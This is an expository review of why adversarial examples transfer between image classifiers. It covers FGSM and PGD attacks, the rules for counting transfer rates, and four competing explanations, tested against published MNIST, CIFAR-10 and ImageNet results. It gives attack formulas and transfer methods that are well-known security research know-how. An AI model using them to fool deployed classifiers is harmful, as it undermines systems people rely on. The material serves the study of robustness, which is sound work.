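# Transferability of adversarial examples as a test between rival explanations

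## How transfer between models is defined and measured

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would still give it the original label. It is usually a photograph with a faint pattern of pixel changes. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one model also fools another model trained separately, sometimes with a different architecture or on different data. Researchers compute the example on a surrogate model and then try it, unchanged, on a target model. Papers about attacks often call these the source and the victim.

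The adversarial change is computed on a source model and uses nothing from the target model, including its parameters and gradients. If the target also makes an error, either the change would have harmed almost any model or the two models share some property. Depending on the theory of adversarial vulnerability, this property could be nearly linear behaviour, reliance on predictive but fragile patterns in the data, decision boundaries that lie close together, or loss gradients that point the same way. Measured transfer can help decide among these theories, but a published rate depends a good deal on how researchers counted successful transfers.

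### Budgets and attacks

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an experiment allows, as measured by a norm. The ℓ2 norm is the length of the perturbation, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an 8-bit image has steps of 1/255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every pixel move by up to eight steps. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) uses budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 5 for ℓ2 in its benchmark on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The same ε allows larger perturbations under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2, because an ℓ∞ budget of ε permits an ℓ2 length of up to ε√n on an image with n pixel values. On the 784-pixel handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, for example, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25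 permits an ℓ2 length of up to 7.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss that training tries to lower. The term ∇ₓL is the input gradient, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel. In words: shift every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, this one step drove a linear softmax classifier to 99.9% error and a maxout network, a type of neural network, to 89.4%. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, also use an ℓ2 version, which divides the gradient by its own length in place of taking signs:

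x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller stride α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The operator Π moves the result back to the nearest point inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This conjecture concerns the model under attack and does not cover other models.

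### The first measurements

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, before either method existed. For each image x and a chosen wrong label l, their attack searched for the smallest perturbation r (in ℓ2) that made the model classify x + r as l while keeping all pixels in the valid range. The perturbation size was therefore not fixed in advance. They reported it as a root-mean-square change per pixel, which on MNIST can be multiplied by 28 to get the ℓ2 length.

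One experiment compared six MNIST classifiers: three linear ones, two small neural networks and one built on an autoencoder. Transfer between the two network architectures was modest and uneven. Examples computed on the network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused 20.3% error on the network with two hidden layers of 100 units, while examples computed on the smaller network caused only 6.6% error on the larger one. Random Gaussian noise larger than either set of perturbations caused no errors on either network.

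The other experiment varied the training data. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two disjoint halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other, and computed adversarial examples from the test images. They then enlarged the perturbations to a common size of 0.1 per pixel (an ℓ2 length of 2.8) and tested them again.

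| Surrogate (hidden layers, data) | Target (hidden layers, data) | Target error, smallest perturbation (0.058–0.062) | Target error, enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100, half 1 | 123-456, half 1 | 26.2% | 98% |
| 123-456, half 1 | 100-100, half 1 | 6.25% | 96% |
| 100-100, half 1 | 100-100, half 2 | 5.9% | 43% |
| 123-456, half 1 | 100-100, half 2 | 5.1% | 22% |
| 100-100, half 2 | 100-100, half 1 | 8.2% | 27% |
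| 100-100, half 2 | 123-456, half 1 | 8.2% | 50% |
| Gaussian noise, similar size | all three networks | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

The networks already misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test images, so the transfer between disjoint halves in the third column is only a few percentage points above that baseline. The enlarged perturbations give much stronger evidence of transfer. The shortest perturbations probably transfer less because the search for them stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary (the surface where its predicted class changes), so a target whose boundary lies slightly further out will still classify the image correctly.

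In the enlarged condition, changing the training data also reduced transfer more than changing the architecture did. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the opposite order, ranking transfer to "same architecture, different data" as easier than transfer to "different architecture". However, three small networks are weak evidence for any general ranking.

### Counting transfer

The transfer rate is the share of examples fooling the surrogate model that also fool the target model. Authors differ over which images they count, and this choice can change the rate by more than the effect under study.

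In a made-up example, a surrogate classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, a target classifies 800 correctly, and both are right on 760. A researcher attacks the surrogate on every image and gives all 1,000 resulting images to the target, which misclassifies 400. The target had already misclassified 200 of these before the attack. Another 18 come from the 40 images that only the target originally classified correctly. Among the 760 images that both models originally classified correctly, the attack succeeds on the surrogate for 570 and fails for 190. The target misclassifies 171 of those 570 and 11 of those 190.

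| Images admitted to the count | Target errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 400 of 1,000 | 40.0% |
| Target right beforehand | 200 of 800 | 25.0% |
| Both models right beforehand | 182 of 760 | 23.9% |
| Both right beforehand, and attack succeeded on the surrogate | 171 of 570 | 30.0% |

Papers use all four rules, or close variants of them. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, defines the success rate as the target's error rate over all the adversarial examples. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the target classified correctly before the attack. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) keeps only the 19,025 images that all seven of its models classified correctly. *Transferable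 Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) divides by the number of examples that fooled the surrogate.

The unfiltered rule can count errors that a model already made as transfer. In the six-classifier experiment of Szegedy and colleagues, a heavily regularised linear classifier had an error rate of 21.1% on adversarial examples from the 100-100 network and 21.2% on the unaltered images. Existing errors may also explain why, in the review by Wang, Ge and colleagues, three attacks had nearly the same success rates against a network trained to resist adversarial examples (40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6%), although their rates against an ordinary network varied widely (54.6%, 36.5% and 57.9%).

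Strict filters also have drawbacks. Images that every model classifies correctly are presumably easier than average, and the set shrinks whenever a new model is added to the comparison. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* reports the target's accuracy instead of a success rate because a sensible success rate requires clean images that all the targets classify correctly, which makes it awkward to add models later.

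### Any error, a chosen error and the same error

An untargeted transfer rate counts any mistake by the target model. In a targeted attack, the researcher picks a wrong class in advance, and the example counts only if the target model outputs that class. After an untargeted attack, researchers can separately measure how often the surrogate and target give the same wrong answer. If 60 of the 171 transferring examples in the invented case received the same wrong label from both models, the untargeted rate would be 30.0% (171 of 570) and the agreement rate 10.5% (60 of 570). Researchers could not work out the targeted rate from these figures and would need a new set of examples to measure it.

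An attack can succeed far more often on the model it was built on than on other models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ran PGD on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The targeted version, which aims for a chosen class, succeeded 99.4% of the time on ResNet-50 and 0.0% of the time on three other architectures. The untargeted version averaged 6.2% on those three. OPS, an attack designed for transfer, reached 71.9% untargeted and 11.7% targeted.

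A target model can make an untargeted error simply because the perturbation has degraded the image, and such errors tend to be classes that the model already considered likely. Ozbulak and colleagues found that the model assigned 71% of their transferring ImageNet examples to one of the five classes it had ranked highest for the unaltered image. Of the examples that began as pictures of dogs and their relatives, 84% were assigned to another class in the same group. Degradation may have contributed to these errors, because the study used a large PGD budget of 38/255 to collect many transferring examples.

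Agreement between two models on a wrong class is weaker evidence than a simple chance calculation suggests. If errors were spread evenly over MNIST's nine wrong digits, two models that both erred would agree one time in nine by chance. Errors are not spread evenly, so a fair baseline is how often the two models give the same wrong answer on images corrupted in some non-adversarial way. When an attack targets an arbitrary class and the second model outputs that class, the result is much harder to explain by corruption alone. With only two classes, as in deepfake detection, targeted and untargeted success are the same, because there is only one wrong answer.

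### What else moves the rate

Researchers who infer a cause from a transfer rate have to control for the perturbation budget, the strength of the attack, the accuracy of the target model, any training data the two models share, and the error that random noise of the same size would cause.

The perturbation budget has a large effect on transfer rates. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues cut the untargeted ℓ∞ budget from 16/255 to 4/255, the average success rate for OPS fell from 71.9% to 14.3%. They suggest that high untargeted rates at the larger budget may reflect distortion that would harm any model. The fall alone does not establish this, because a shorter step along a direction that two models share would also cross fewer boundaries. Still, it shows that rates from different budgets are not comparable. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) avoids choosing a single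 budget by treating the success rate as a function of distortion.

A stronger attack on the surrogate can transfer less. In tests by Wang, Ge and colleagues, one FGSM step fooled ResNet-50, the surrogate, on 49.2% of images and another network, VGG-16, on 54.6%. Ten smaller steps, with the same limit on the total change to each image, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% and VGG-16 on only 36.5%. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had already noted that the kinds of adversarial example hardest to resist through adversarial training (training on such examples with their correct labels) were less likely to transfer. A low transfer rate may therefore mean that the attack is too closely fitted to peculiarities of the surrogate, even where the two models share a weakness. Counting only images that fool the surrogate makes the rates harder to compare, because weak and strong attacks leave different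 sets of images in the count.

Filtering deals with the target's ordinary mistakes, but targets also differ in how easily any attack fools them. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* argues that a measure of transfer should not depend on the target's own robustness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide the transfer rate by the success rate of the same attack computed directly on the target. Among their adversarially trained models, PGD examples from a ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B 8.4% of the time and ConvNeXt-B 1.4% of the time, a sixfold difference. Direct attacks succeeded 42.0% of the time on ViT-B and 14.2% on ConvNeXt-B. Division gives 20% and about 10%, which is only about a twofold difference, so most of the original gap came from the targets' own robustness.

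Shared training data is harder to remove, and it can strongly affect transfer. When MNIST was split into halves, adversarial examples with enlarged perturbations transferred at 96–98% between networks trained on the same half and at 22–50% between networks trained on different halves. Even disjoint halves are samples from one source. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, shows two logistic regression models that were trained on different subsets of MNIST 3s and 7s but learned similar weights, and so have similar adversarial examples. Transfer between disjoint training sets rules out memorised images as the common cause, but the cause could still be either the way the models learn or what the two sets of images have in common.

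The error rate under random noise is the floor for measuring transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear score w·x to explain why this floor is usually low. Moving each of n pixels by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A random perturbation with zero mean leaves the score unchanged on average, because its effects on the score mostly cancel. If the weights are of similar size and each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the typical change is about εm√n. For an MNIST image, that is 28 times smaller than the aligned change. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, the full range of a pixel, the digits were hardly readable but accuracy was still 51%. The floor varies with the model. Noise at 0.3 per pixel caused about 5% error on their two small networks and 15.6% on a lightly regularised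 linear classifier, which had misclassified 6.7% of the images before any noise.

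## What four explanations predict about transfer

Transfer can test an explanation only if the explanation implies that two models have something in common. Szegedy and colleagues first suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny, very improbable pockets, scattered through image space as densely as the rational numbers are among the reals. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the analogy with a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gives the wrong answer for every rational number. It will almost certainly classify a randomly drawn number correctly, yet there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. If deep networks were like this, there would be no reason for two networks to have pockets in the same places, so Goodfellow and colleagues treat transfer as evidence against the idea.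 Their own explanation and three later ones each identify something that separately trained models could share.

### Linear behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues begin with the limited precision of images. A sensible classifier would ignore changes too small for an 8-bit image to record. A linear classifier responds to them because their effects on its score add up when they all follow the signs of its weights:

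w·(x + ε·sign(w)) = w·x + ε Σ|wᵢ|

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.01, their absolute values add up to 30.72, so a budget of 8/255 can shift the score by 0.96. In logistic regression the score is the log-odds, so this shift can lower a predicted probability from 70% to 47%. Changing each value by the same amount but with random signs would typically move the score by only about 0.017, if the weights are similar in size.

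Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers have made deep networks nearly linear. Rectified linear units, for example, pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Engineers also tune the older sigmoid units to operate mostly in the range where their response is almost linear. This makes networks easier to train but, according to this explanation, also makes them more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

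A perturbation raises a model's loss if it is large enough and has a positive dot product with the input gradient. Many directions have a positive dot product, so a perturbation computed on one model has a fair chance of working on another. To explain why the second model often makes the same mistake, Goodfellow and colleagues also hypothesise that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier for the same training set. Because learning generalises, this classifier learns roughly the same weights from different subsets of the data, so its adversarial examples are stable too.

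"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" predicts that different models will assign an adversarial example to the same wrong class. It also predicts that a network should agree more with a linear classifier than with a radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly non-linear model that gives a confident answer only near a learned centre. The paper's linearity hypothesis further implies that examples computed on a linear classifier should fool deep networks, and that transfer should survive a change of training data.

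Tanay and Griffin's first objection is that the score, w·x, also grows with the number of pixels, so the relative effect of the perturbation stays constant. They trained linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s at the usual MNIST size of 28 by 28 pixels and at 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. The ℓ2 length of the perturbation needed to fool them on 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the width of the image, so the typical change per pixel hardly differed. A shift of 0.96 therefore has to be judged against the usual size of the scores. I think this objection succeeds against the claim that high dimension alone makes models vulnerable.

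It weakens the explanation of transfer less, because that explanation depends on the direction of the perturbation and on the difference between an aligned change and a random one.

Their second objection is a linear classification problem without adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes, learned weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. Moving an image across this boundary means turning the right half from black to white, and a person would then label it differently too. Linear behaviour is therefore not sufficient for adversarial examples, and the linear explanation needs some further fact about the data to predict where they will occur.

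*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), cited here as *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), attacks the premise about deep networks.

Networks built from rectified linear units are exactly linear within small regions of image space, and the slope changes from one region to the next. The paper reports that an image and its FGSM example lie in different regions, and that a path in the FGSM direction crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result rules out a strict version, in which the image and its adversarial example share one linear region. But a looser version requires only that the slope change little along the path, and the number of regions crossed does not measure how much it changes.

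### Predictive but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to the data. They note that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust, and propose that models fail because they rely on patterns that do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

Their definitions assume two classes, with the label y equal to −1 or +1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the pictured object is. They shift and scale each feature to have a mean of zero and a variance of one across the data distribution. Then:

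- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ. On average, its sign agrees with the label.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[inf y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where the infimum (the lowest value) runs over all the perturbations δ that the budget allows. It still predicts the label after the worst permitted change to each image.
- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

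Suppose the linear score from the earlier calculation has, after subtracting a constant, a mean of zero and a variance of one, and that its average agreement with the label, y·f(x), is 0.6. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower y·f(x) by 0.96 on every image, ignoring the limits on pixel values. The average falls to −0.36, so the feature on average favors the wrong class. If the weights were a fifth as large, the attacker could lower y·f(x) by only 0.19, leaving an average of 0.41, and the feature would be robust. But weights that small can give a variance of one only if they lie along directions in which the images vary a great deal.

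Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, robust or not, while adversarial training penalises it for using features that an attacker can reverse. To test whether adversarial vulnerability comes from the data, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each original image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to the two in nearly the same way. They then gave the adjusted image the original image's label. This was meant to ensure that only features used by the robust network would predict the labels.

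A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way classified 85.4% of the unaltered test images correctly, and 21.9% under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A network trained the same way on the original images scored 95.3% and 0%. A network's vulnerability after ordinary training therefore depends partly on the data, which is hard to explain by near-linearity alone. But the adversarially trained network scored 70.9% under the same attack, so changing the data recovered less than a third of its robustness.

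Ilyas and colleagues derive transfer from this explanation. Fragile patterns belong to the data distribution, so models trained on independent samples will probably learn similar ones, and a perturbation that reverses a pattern for one model will reverse it for the other. They also predict that architectures that can learn more from the surrogate's fragile patterns will be fooled more often by its adversarial examples. Conversely, in a thought experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, two models use separate sets of input features, and examples made specifically for one should not fool the other.

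This explanation also predicts which wrong class a model will output, at least for targeted attacks. A perturbation that adds a pattern typical of cats should make every model that uses the pattern more likely to output "cat".

Ilyas and colleagues say that adversarial vulnerability may also have other causes. They accept that some adversarial examples exploit no useful feature, so a few examples that fail to transfer would not refute their account. Two models could also share a fault that predicts nothing, perhaps because similar training produced similar interference from superposition (the encoding of more features than a layer has dimensions), so transfer alone would not confirm the account either. Its distinctive claim is that transferable perturbations contain information about the class that models mistake the image for.

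### Boundaries close to the data

Tanay and Griffin observe that real images fill only a thin region of image space. A decision boundary can separate the classes well within that region and still extend beyond it at a shallow angle, passing close to the images. A short step out of the region toward the boundary then crosses it, but a random step of the same length almost never does.

They work this out for linear classifiers, using the nearest centroid classifier as a reference. The reference classifier assigns an image to the class whose mean image is closer, so its weight vector points from one class mean to the other. The deviation angle is the angle between this vector and that of the classifier under study. When the angle is small, fooling the classifier means moving an image towards the mean of the other class, which tends to be a large and visible change. When the angle is near 90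 degrees, a small change almost perpendicular to the line between the class means is enough.

Tilting a boundary can have very little effect on accuracy. If the images do not vary along some direction, adding that direction to the weight vector changes none of the predicted labels. Tanay and Griffin calculate a case in which the data have a variance of 1 along one direction and a millionth along another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction changes the predicted label of only 0.2% of the data, but it shrinks the distance from a typical image to the boundary to about 16% of its original value.

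Some tilts improve accuracy, while others come from overfitting. On MNIST 3s and 7s, Tanay and Griffin varied the regularisation of an SVM, the penalty that limits how closely it fits the training images. The deviation angle ranged from about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation to about 83 with the weakest. Test error was lowest in between. At the weak end, training error approached zero, test error rose and the weights looked like random noise. The perturbations that fool deep networks also look like noise, so Tanay and Griffin conjecture that these networks are overfitted in a similar way.

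They do not discuss transfer between models, but their geometry gives different predictions for the two causes of tilt. In a version of the black-and-white problem with 5% of the images replaced by pure noise, an SVM that fitted every training image had a deviation angle of about 87 degrees. A second SVM, fitted to fresh noise, would presumably tilt in another direction. In a space of 10,000 dimensions the two directions would probably be almost perpendicular, so adversarial examples would hardly transfer. If deep networks were vulnerable only for this reason, the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues measured between networks trained on disjoint halves of MNIST would be difficult to explain.

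A tilt that improves accuracy depends on the data distribution, so separately trained models should share it. Suppose two independent, normally distributed measurements distinguish two classes. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each measurement alone gives 84% accuracy, and the best combination gives 92%. The best linear classifier weights each measurement by its difference in means divided by its variance, so the second gets ten times the weight. The deviation angle is 79 degrees, and a change of length 0.2 moves the average member of a class to the boundary.

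Overfitting does not cause this tilt. By the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, the second measurement is a useful, non-robust feature. A perturbation with an ℓ2 size of up to 0.2 can lower its average agreement with the label from 0.71 to −0.71, but can lower the first measurement's agreement only to 0.57. Ilyas and colleagues analyse the same kind of problem, with two normally distributed classes, and attribute vulnerability to a mismatch between the distances the classifier uses and those that limit the attacker. The feature account and the boundary account describe the same situation here, but they differ on overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues reject overfitting as the main cause because they find that adversarial perturbations carry information that generalises to new images.

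Shared tilts could also come from how researchers prepare the data. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to have the same variance before training, their SVM put most of its weight on a few pixels near the edge of the image that rarely varied. Its deviation angle was about 86 degrees, and its test error was only 1.2%. Two models trained after the same rescaling would probably tilt towards the same pixels.

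Tramèr and colleagues explicitly link transfer to the models' decision boundaries. One can start from an image, move in the surrogate's adversarial direction, and measure the distance to each model's boundary. For example, if the surrogate's boundary is at 2.0 and the target's is at 2.4, a perturbation of length 5 crosses both, but one of length 2.1 fools only the surrogate. Transfer should therefore increase as a perturbation goes further past the surrogate's boundary.

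Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjecture that adversarial training removes tilts in the decision boundary along low-variance directions. If so, the geometric account predicts that examples from an ordinary surrogate should transfer poorly to an adversarially trained target, because they push inputs in directions that have little effect on the target's output. The feature account also predicts poor transfer, so this result alone could not decide between them.

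### Aligned gradients

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) measures transfer by the target model's loss on an adversarial example made using another model, not only by whether the example fools the target. If the target's loss is close to linear over the distance of the attack, an ℓ2 perturbation along the other model's input gradient raises that loss by about the product of the perturbation's size, the length of the target's input gradient, and the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. This account therefore predicts more transfer between models whose gradients point in similar directions, and more successful attacks on targets with larger gradients.

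Demontis and colleagues add the prediction that simpler surrogates should produce examples that transfer better, because their loss surfaces should be more stable. The loss surface of a complex, weakly regularised model may change a good deal when the model is retrained on another sample from the same source, so an attack can settle on a peak that exists only for that particular surrogate. This comparison applies only within one learning algorithm, since neither complexity nor the variability of the loss is comparable between, for example, an SVM and a neural network.

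Gradient alignment is an immediate condition for transfer, but it does not explain why the gradients align. The other three accounts each offer a reason. Two networks that resemble the same linear classifier will have gradients close to its weight vector or its negative. Networks that rely on the same fragile patterns will both be sensitive to changes in those patterns. Decision boundaries that tilt the same way will have similar perpendiculars, and near a boundary the gradient usually points along the perpendicular. All three accounts therefore predict high cosine similarity between the gradients of models that share adversarial examples.

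The account does conflict with the others on whether the slope at the original image is enough to predict transfer. If the target's boundary is flat, a perturbation with a cosine of 0.2 to the target's gradient must be five times as long as the shortest one that would fool the target. Poorly aligned models can therefore show high transfer rates if the perturbation budget is large. The loss surface may also curve, so gradients that agree at the image may diverge further along the path. A cosine of 0.2 is still far above chance, since random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

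### Results that would separate the accounts

Two logistic regression models trained on the same kind of data could fit all four accounts. They are linear, may rely on the same fragile patterns, and have similar boundaries and gradients. Transfer between them would therefore provide little evidence about which account is right. More informative experiments vary one of these properties while holding others fixed, or test for transfer where one account predicts it and another does not.

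The boundary and gradient accounts are hard to refute in their simplest forms. An example that fools the target model has crossed its boundary by definition, so finding a nearby boundary in that direction is little further evidence for the boundary account. The gradient formula must hold for a small enough perturbation of a smooth loss. Experiments could refute the more specific claims that boundaries tilt along low-variance directions because of overfitting, and that gradients at the original image still predict transfer at the perturbation sizes researchers use.

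In the table, "stated" marks predictions that an account's proponents make themselves, and "inferred" marks those that follow from their premises.

| Observation | Linearity | Non-robust features | Boundary geometry | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-to-deep transfer | Inferred: common, because deep networks resemble a linear classifier | Inferred: limited to fragile patterns that a linear model can use | Inferred: common only if linear and deep models tilt alike | Inferred: greater for pairs with a higher cosine |
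| Agreement on the wrong class | Stated: frequent | Inferred: frequent if the perturbation adds a pattern of that class | Inferred: frequent if boundaries between the same classes tilt alike | No clear prediction with more than two classes, because the gradient shows how to raise the loss on the correct label |
| Gradient cosine | Inferred: well above chance, even with different training data | Inferred: higher when models use more of the same fragile patterns | Inferred: high for shared tilts, near zero for unrelated ones | Stated: transfer rises with the cosine |
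| Number of shared directions | Inferred: large, because many directions raise the loss | Stated: shared directions correspond to fragile patterns that both models use | Inferred: large if the boundaries stay close in many directions | Inferred: larger when gradients are better aligned |
| Effect of surrogate training | Inferred: training that makes a surrogate less linear reduces transfer | Inferred: adversarial training changes which patterns the examples exploit | Inferred: overfitting reduces transfer between training sets | Stated: stronger regularisation improves transfer |
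| Examples that do not transfer | Inferred: uncommon at large budgets | Stated: possible, but they do not teach a new model to classify ordinary images | Inferred: expected where a tilt is peculiar to one model | Inferred: expected where the cosine is near or below zero |
| Result that would count against the account | Deep networks share errors with one another but not with an accurate linear model | Transferable perturbations contain no information that helps classify ordinary images | Perturbations that transfer do not favour low-variance directions; for the overfitting version, strong transfer between disjoint training sets | Transfer does not follow the cosine when budget and target gradient length are fixed |

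## Transfer between linear and nonlinear models

Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that deep networks resemble the linear classifier for the same data. If so, a linear classifier should repeat a deep network's mistakes. To test this, they used a deep maxout network as the surrogate. Each of its units outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. The targets were a shallow softmax classifier, which computes a linear score for each digit and converts the ten scores into probabilities, and the shallow RBF network described earlier, which is strongly non-linear.

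| Target | Same wrong class as maxout, over all maxout errors | Same wrong class as maxout, when both models err | Share of maxout errors that the target also gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 54.6% | 84.6% | about 65% |
| RBF | 16.0% | 54.3% | about 29% |

The last column follows from the other two, because two models can agree on a wrong class only when both are wrong. The maxout examples fooled the softmax classifier about twice as often as they fooled the RBF network, and Goodfellow and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the first column to this difference. Comparing only shared errors is fairer, and the linear model still leads by 30 percentage points.

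Linearity leaves many of the maxout network's errors unexplained. Out of 100 examples that fool the maxout network, the softmax classifier, which is linear, gives the same wrong answer on about 55, a different wrong answer on about 10 and the right answer on about 35. It therefore fails to predict about 45% of the maxout network's errors, and about 15% of those on examples that both models misclassify. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that their hypothesis does not explain all the errors in either group, and claim only that it explains a significant proportion.

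Even that proportion may be too high. The RBF network agreed with the maxout network on 54.3% of their shared errors and with the softmax classifier on 53.6%, from which Goodfellow and colleagues infer that the RBF network is partly linear. But some digits look alike, which could also produce agreement, and they did not report a baseline for agreement on ordinarily corrupted digits. The RBF network's wrong answers may also be weak evidence, because it had little confidence in its errors when attacked directly. Under FGSM at an ε of 0.25, it erred on 55.4% of digits with an average confidence of 1.2% in those errors, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits.

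The softmax and maxout models may have learned the same fragile patterns, so even high agreement would not show that linearity is the reason. A more informative target would be a model trained on the same data that responds to its input quite differently.

### Trees and nearest neighbours

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) tried five kinds of MNIST classifier as both surrogate and target: a deep convolutional network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbours classifier. A decision tree compares one pixel at a time with a threshold and follows the matching branch until it reaches a digit. A nearest-neighbours classifier stores the training images and gives a new image the most common label among the few closest to it.

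They used FGSM with ε = 0.25 on three of the surrogates and a step along the weight vector for the SVM. They tuned these attacks to produce perturbations of similar size, with an average ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute pixel changes) of 11.5%. The attack on the tree has no setting for perturbation size, and its perturbations averaged only 1.05%, so transfer from the tree is not comparable with transfer from the other surrogates.

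Logistic regression was an effective surrogate. The SVM misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial examples crafted on this surrogate, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. Depending on the surrogate, error rates ranged from 47.20% to 89.29% for the tree, the easiest target overall, and from 0.82% to 38.27% for the deep network, the hardest. A sixth classifier, which took a vote among the other five, misclassified up to 44.14%, with the highest rate when logistic regression was the surrogate.

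Examples from logistic regression fooled a tree far more often than they fooled a deep network. Part of the deep network's resistance to examples from other models is resistance to FGSM at this budget, since even FGSM examples computed on the network itself fooled it on no more than 38.27% of images. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears against the idea that deep networks resemble linear classifiers.

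One result does fit the linear account's premise that linear classifiers learn much the same weights from different samples. Papernot and colleagues also trained five copies of each classifier on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Adversarial examples transferred between copies of logistic regression more than 94% of the time, and between copies of the deep network at least 49% of the time.

Linearity does not explain transfer to a decision tree as easily. The tree's output is constant until some pixel crosses a threshold, so its input gradient is zero almost everywhere. It also uses only a few pixels to classify each image, so small effects cannot add up across many pixels. If a tree shares adversarial examples with logistic regression, the cause is more likely to be in the data. For example, suppose ink at a certain pixel is evidence against a 3. Logistic regression gives that pixel a negative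 weight for 3, FGSM adds ink there, and a tree that has learned the same association takes the wrong branch.

The size of the perturbation may explain some or all of this transfer. An ε of 0.25 moves each pixel by a quarter of its range, and random changes of that size would also push many pixels across thresholds. Papernot and colleagues report no control with random changes, so it is unclear how much of the 87.42% reflects anything the two models share.

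Papernot and colleagues also trained logistic regression to imitate each classifier by querying it for labels, which bears on whether resemblance to a linear model predicts vulnerability. After nine rounds, the best imitation matched the decision tree on 41.93% of the test digits and the nearest-neighbours classifier on 71.02%. Yet the tree was the easiest model to fool, and they describe nearest neighbours as resilient. The comparison is only suggestive, because many of the queries were perturbed images, and erratic answers from the tree may have made its imitation less accurate.

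The geometry of nearest neighbours suggests why it resists. For a perturbation r and two stored images a and b:

‖x + r − a‖² − ‖x + r − b‖² = ‖x − a‖² − ‖x − b‖² + 2r·(b − a)

The length of r cancels, so the comparison changes only as far as r points from a towards b. Each such comparison is linear in the input, so linearity alone does not make the classifier easy to fool. Its boundary differs from an SVM's in direction. It is perpendicular to the line between two real digits, so it cannot tilt towards pixels on which the stored digits never differ. Tanay and Griffin's boundary account explains this case better than the linear account does.

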